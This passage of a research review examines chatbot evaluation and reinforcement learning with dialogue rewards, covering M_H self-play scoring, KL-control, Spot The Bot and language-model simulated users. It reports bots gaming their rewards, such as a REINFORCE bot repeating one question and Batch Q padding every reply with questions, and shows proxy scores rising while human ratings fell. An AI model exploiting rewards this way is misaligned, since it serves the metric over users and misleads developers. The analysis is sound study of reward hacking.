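The authors answered that M_H combines several aims that can conflict, which should make it harder to satisfy them all with one trick, and that they meant it for judging finished bots. In the reviews of Ghandeharioun and colleagues' paper, the area chair largely accepted the second answer, calling the worry "theoretical at the moment" because no bot in the study had trained on the self-play score. The area chair still thought self-play results might be "too optimistic", and asked the authors to discuss the problem or, preferably, to pair every bot with the same stable partner.

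Ghandeharioun and colleagues chose to discuss the risk that bots could exploit the score. In the June 2019 version, they say only that they expect the combined score to be less exploitable and that nobody should optimise its parts separately in self-play. The final version has a longer warning and recommends an outside or fixed partner. It also adds a check for copied training dialogue, which rules out long verbatim recitation by the twelve bots tested. The check looked only for exact matches, so a bot that changed one word per line would have passed.

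The first answer, about conflicting aims, is weaker than it sounds because M_H is a weighted sum. Each extra unit of a measure changes the score by the same amount, however extreme the conversation already is, so optimising the score rewards a bot for pushing its measures to their limits. If the relevant weights are positive, a bot that repeated one long, cheerful question would score well on several measures at once.

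### Training bots in self-play

The worry soon applied in practice, because the same group began using ingredients of the score as rewards. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019) came closest to what Reviewer 1 had described. They started with a VHRED bot trained on Reddit and trained it further through conversations with a copy of itself. The copy stayed fixed so that it couldn't adapt to the bot. Each conversation began with a random line from the training set and stopped after seven utterances, because longer conversations were more likely to degenerate and go off topic.

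Saleh and colleagues rewarded positive sentiment, questions and similarity to the partner's last utterance, and penalised repetition and toxic language. They compared two ways of learning from these rewards. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, adjusts the probability of each word. Their own method, VHRL, also adjusts the random draw that VHRED makes for each utterance, which gives it some control over the reply as a whole.

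When the only reward was for asking questions, REINFORCE earned more of it than VHRL by learning to repeat a single question. People who then chatted with the bots gave the REINFORCE bot 2.39 for quality and 2.45 for diversity, the lowest marks among the ten bots compared. They gave the VHRL bot 3.27 and 4.47, the highest. A developer who chose between the two by reward would therefore have picked the worse bot. The REINFORCE bot also had the longest chats of the ten, so a long chat doesn't necessarily mean that the user is engaged.

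When Saleh and colleagues combined all five rewards, giving the repetition penalty half the total weight, the REINFORCE bot's quality rating rose to 2.89. This is decent evidence for the authors' belief that a mixture of rewards is harder to exploit, at least when it includes a strong penalty for an obvious exploit such as repetition.

The mixture did little for quality beyond that. The original bot, before any reinforcement learning, scored 2.84, and VHRL with all five rewards scored 2.91. The paper gives no margins of error for these averages, and a gap of .07 is too small to mean much. The evidence is stronger that VHRL can change a bot's behaviour without spoiling the conversation. The original bot swore in 1.5% of its replies to test utterances, and training against toxicity cut that rate by more than two thirds.

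### Training bots on people's reactions

The group also tried rewards from conversations with real people, which avoids having a bot play its own user. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a fixed record and can't try anything new. The record held 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot replies, collected from more than 40 bots.

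Six of the seven rewards were versions of measures in M_H: the user's sentiment, changes in that sentiment, laughter, the number of words the user wrote, similarity and questions. The seventh was the length of the conversation. The weights were nearly equal, from .12 to .16, so this tested the measures in the score, not the fitted formula.

Batch Q, a plain version of the algorithm, still learned to exploit its mixture of seven rewards, perhaps because none of them penalised repetition or nonsense. It asked a question every turn and filled each reply to the limit of 30 words or word pieces, with lines such as "where did you say to me?" People rated its quality at 1.87.

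The remedy was to charge the bot for straying from ordinary language. Jaques and colleagues trained it to maximise

$$L(q)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_q[r]}{c}-D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where r is the reward, p gives the probabilities that the original bot assigns to possible replies, and q gives those of the bot in training. The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p, and c sets the balance between the two terms.

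The penalty for a single word is the logarithm of its probability under the bot in training divided by its probability under the original bot. If the bot in training gives a word a probability of .9 and the original gave it .3, the penalty is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the original gave it .001, the penalty is about 6.8. With c set to 2, as in the paper, the word would have to bring in about 11.4 more reward in the second case than in the first to be equally worthwhile. The penalty therefore discourages nonsense much more than a shift towards politeness.

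Jaques and colleagues called this KL-control. Bots trained with it received quality ratings between 2.33 and 2.60, and their language became more polite and cheerful. But according to a footnote, they drew better reactions from users than the original bot without getting better quality ratings.

In a follow-up paper, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) reprinted most of the earlier results beside the rating of the bot that the training had started from. That bot scored 3.11 for quality, and the two KL-control bots in the table scored lower, at 2.38 and 2.33.

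For the main experiment in the 2020 paper, the researchers used a larger record of 45,179 pairs and revised the rewards. They compared 30 candidate rewards with users' votes on individual replies and kept eight, including two that discouraged repetition. They recruited 80 workers on Mechanical Turk, who gave 600 ratings after chats of at least six turns. The table shows the bots trained on all eight rewards. The last column combines signs of positive user reactions, such as sentiment and laughter, on a scale where 0 is the average of the bots compared.

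| Bot | Quality | Diversity | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VHRED | 2.65 | 4.05 | -0.04 |
| Batch Q | 1.30 | 1.15 | 0.01 |
| KL-control, Q version | 2.23 | 2.65 | 0.10 |
| KL-control, Ψ version | 1.98 | 2.30 | 0.25 |

Of the trained versions, the Ψ version, which estimates future reward more cautiously, drew the best reactions from users, but they still rated it well below the original bot. The gap is about two standard errors for quality and far larger for diversity. Training had raised the proxy score but lowered the human ratings it was supposed to approximate.

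The researchers also trained eight bots on one reward each. Of these, the bot rewarded for the sentiment of its own lines got the lowest ratings for quality (1.90) and diversity (1.88), although it drew the best reactions from users. In the original study, bots that were more cheerful in self-play had received higher quality ratings. Those bots hadn't been rewarded for cheerfulness, so the more cheerful ones were probably better in other ways too, and a bot trained to be cheerful may lack those other strengths.

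The rewards may be only part of the problem. Jaques and colleagues suggest that their record of conversations was too small, so the bots settled on a narrow range of exchanges that had earned high rewards and repeated them. Offline learning also tends to overvalue replies that the record barely covers. But the researchers accept that their rewards are unlikely to capture everything that makes a conversation good, and they leave open what a bot should optimise. No bot in the three papers was trained on M_H with its fitted weights. The papers do show that people can dislike bots that do well on its components, which is reason enough to check the results with people if the full formula is used as a training target.

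### Are users' reactions better teachers than votes?

Jaques draws a more optimistic lesson from this work. In her website's summary of the 2020 paper, she writes that she and her colleagues got better performance by learning from implicit signals like sentiment instead of manual ratings (the votes users could cast on each reply).

The argument for learning from sentiment is sensible. Voting interrupts a chat, and people seldom voted even when told to, so a bot learning from votes has little data. Every message a user types carries some sentiment, whether or not the user means to give feedback.

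The evidence is mixed. In the 2019 experiment, the bot trained on users' sentiment scored 2.47 for quality, against 2.14 for the bot trained on votes. The margins of error for these scores overlap, but on the sum of all five ratings the sentiment bot scored 15.40 and the vote bot 13.00, a difference of about 2.1 standard errors. That would usually count as significant if sentiment had been the only signal tested, but sentiment was the best of seven alternatives to votes, and four of the seven did worse than votes on quality.

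The advantage of sentiment over votes almost disappeared in the main experiment of the 2020 paper. The bot trained on sentiment was rated 2.60 for quality and the one trained on votes 2.53, while the sum of the ratings was slightly higher for votes, at 14.53 to 14.40. The trained bot with the highest sum, 15.48, was trained with a penalty for repetition, which isn't a signal from the user. Neither sentiment nor votes produced a bot that people rated as highly as the one before training, which had a sum of 16.03.

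The 2020 method also depended on votes more than the summary suggests, because the researchers used them to choose among the 30 candidate rewards. A fairer conclusion is that a small number of votes can help identify which automatic signals are worth using, and those signals can then supply much more feedback.

### Other bots as partners

A stable partner, which the area chair had asked for, would give every bot the same test and act as the user, a role that self-play leaves unfilled. It wouldn't prevent all gaming of the score, because the partner in Saleh and colleagues' experiment was fixed and REINFORCE still exploited the reward for questions, which depends only on what the bot writes.

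Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020), in *Spot The Bot*, changed the partner but kept people as judges. In their tournament, every bot talks to every other bot. They mix these conversations with ones between humans, and crowdworkers label each speaker as human, bot or unsure. A bot beats its partner if it gets the more human label. Different workers see the same conversation cut off at different points, such as after two, three or five exchanges, so the researchers can also estimate how long each bot lasts before people spot it.

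Deriu and colleagues ran tournaments in three domains, with four to six bots in each. Most of the differences between pairs of bots were significant. A bot they had deliberately undertrained came last every time, a basic check that any such method ought to pass.

Human judges make the obvious tricks much less effective, since a person who reads the same question five times will suspect a machine. But each new bot needs new judgements. Six bots make 15 pairs, and 45 conversations per pair makes 675 conversations, each with three segments for two workers to read. The judges save time by reading instead of chatting, but they lose the user's point of view, which was Ghandeharioun and colleagues' reason for preferring live ratings. The method also relies on the assumption that judges can eventually recognise every bot, which was safe in 2020 but is much less safe with today's language models.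 Another limitation is that a bot can seem human without being pleasant to talk to.

### A language model as the user

In *Approximating Online Human Evaluation of Social Chatbots with Prompting*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2023) replaced both the partner and the judge with a large language model, a set-up they call other-play. They object to self-play because the two sides of a social conversation often have different roles. For example, an upset person talks about a problem while a good listener asks about it and sympathises, so a bot built to listen will be a poor substitute for the upset person.

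Svikhnushina and Pu tested the idea on four empathetic chatbots that people had already rated. In the earlier study, people acted out 480 emotional situations with each bot, which produced 1,920 conversations. The researchers gave the same situations to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and told it to speak as a person who felt the emotion in the situation and expected empathy. Each conversation had three messages from the model and three replies from the bot. The same model then scored each transcript, and each bot's rating was its average score.

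The model's scores correlated with human ratings at up to .95 at bot level, compared with .725 for self-play. The .95 is based on four bots, which are too few to show that other-play predicts ratings better than self-play does. With four data points and no real relationship, every value of r from -1 to 1 is equally likely under the usual assumptions, so a result at least as far from zero as .95 would occur 5% of the time. Fisher's method gives a 95% confidence interval from about -.13 to almost 1. The .95 also comes from the best of several prompts, which had both worked examples and instructions.

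Svikhnushina and Pu also used the transcripts to check how well the model played its role. They labelled what the bots were doing in each reply with a classifier, then compared the labels with those from the human conversations.

| Share of bot replies that were questions | With people | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | 53.0% | 52.9% |
| Second reply | 34.8% | 23.9% |
| Third reply | 27.7% | 14.3% |

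The close match in the first row is weak evidence that the model simulates people well, because the researchers took its opening messages from the human conversations. Once the model had to write its own messages, the two sets of conversations became less alike. By the third reply, the bots were asking it about half as many questions as they had asked people, possibly because it explained its feelings more fully and left less to ask about. Svikhnushina and Pu consider the simulation a reasonable approximation, and the overall mix of replies was similar. But the conversations lasted only six turns, and a gap that grows with each reply would matter more in longer ones.

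Using one model as both partner and judge also brings back a form of Reviewer 1's objection. The tested bot no longer controls both sides, but the judge scores conversations in which it wrote half the lines, and it may favour bots that respond well to its own style. A developer who trained a bot against this set-up would be training it to score well with that particular model. Scoring with a different model, and checking some of the scores against human ratings, would at least show when the bot had learned to do this without serving its users better.
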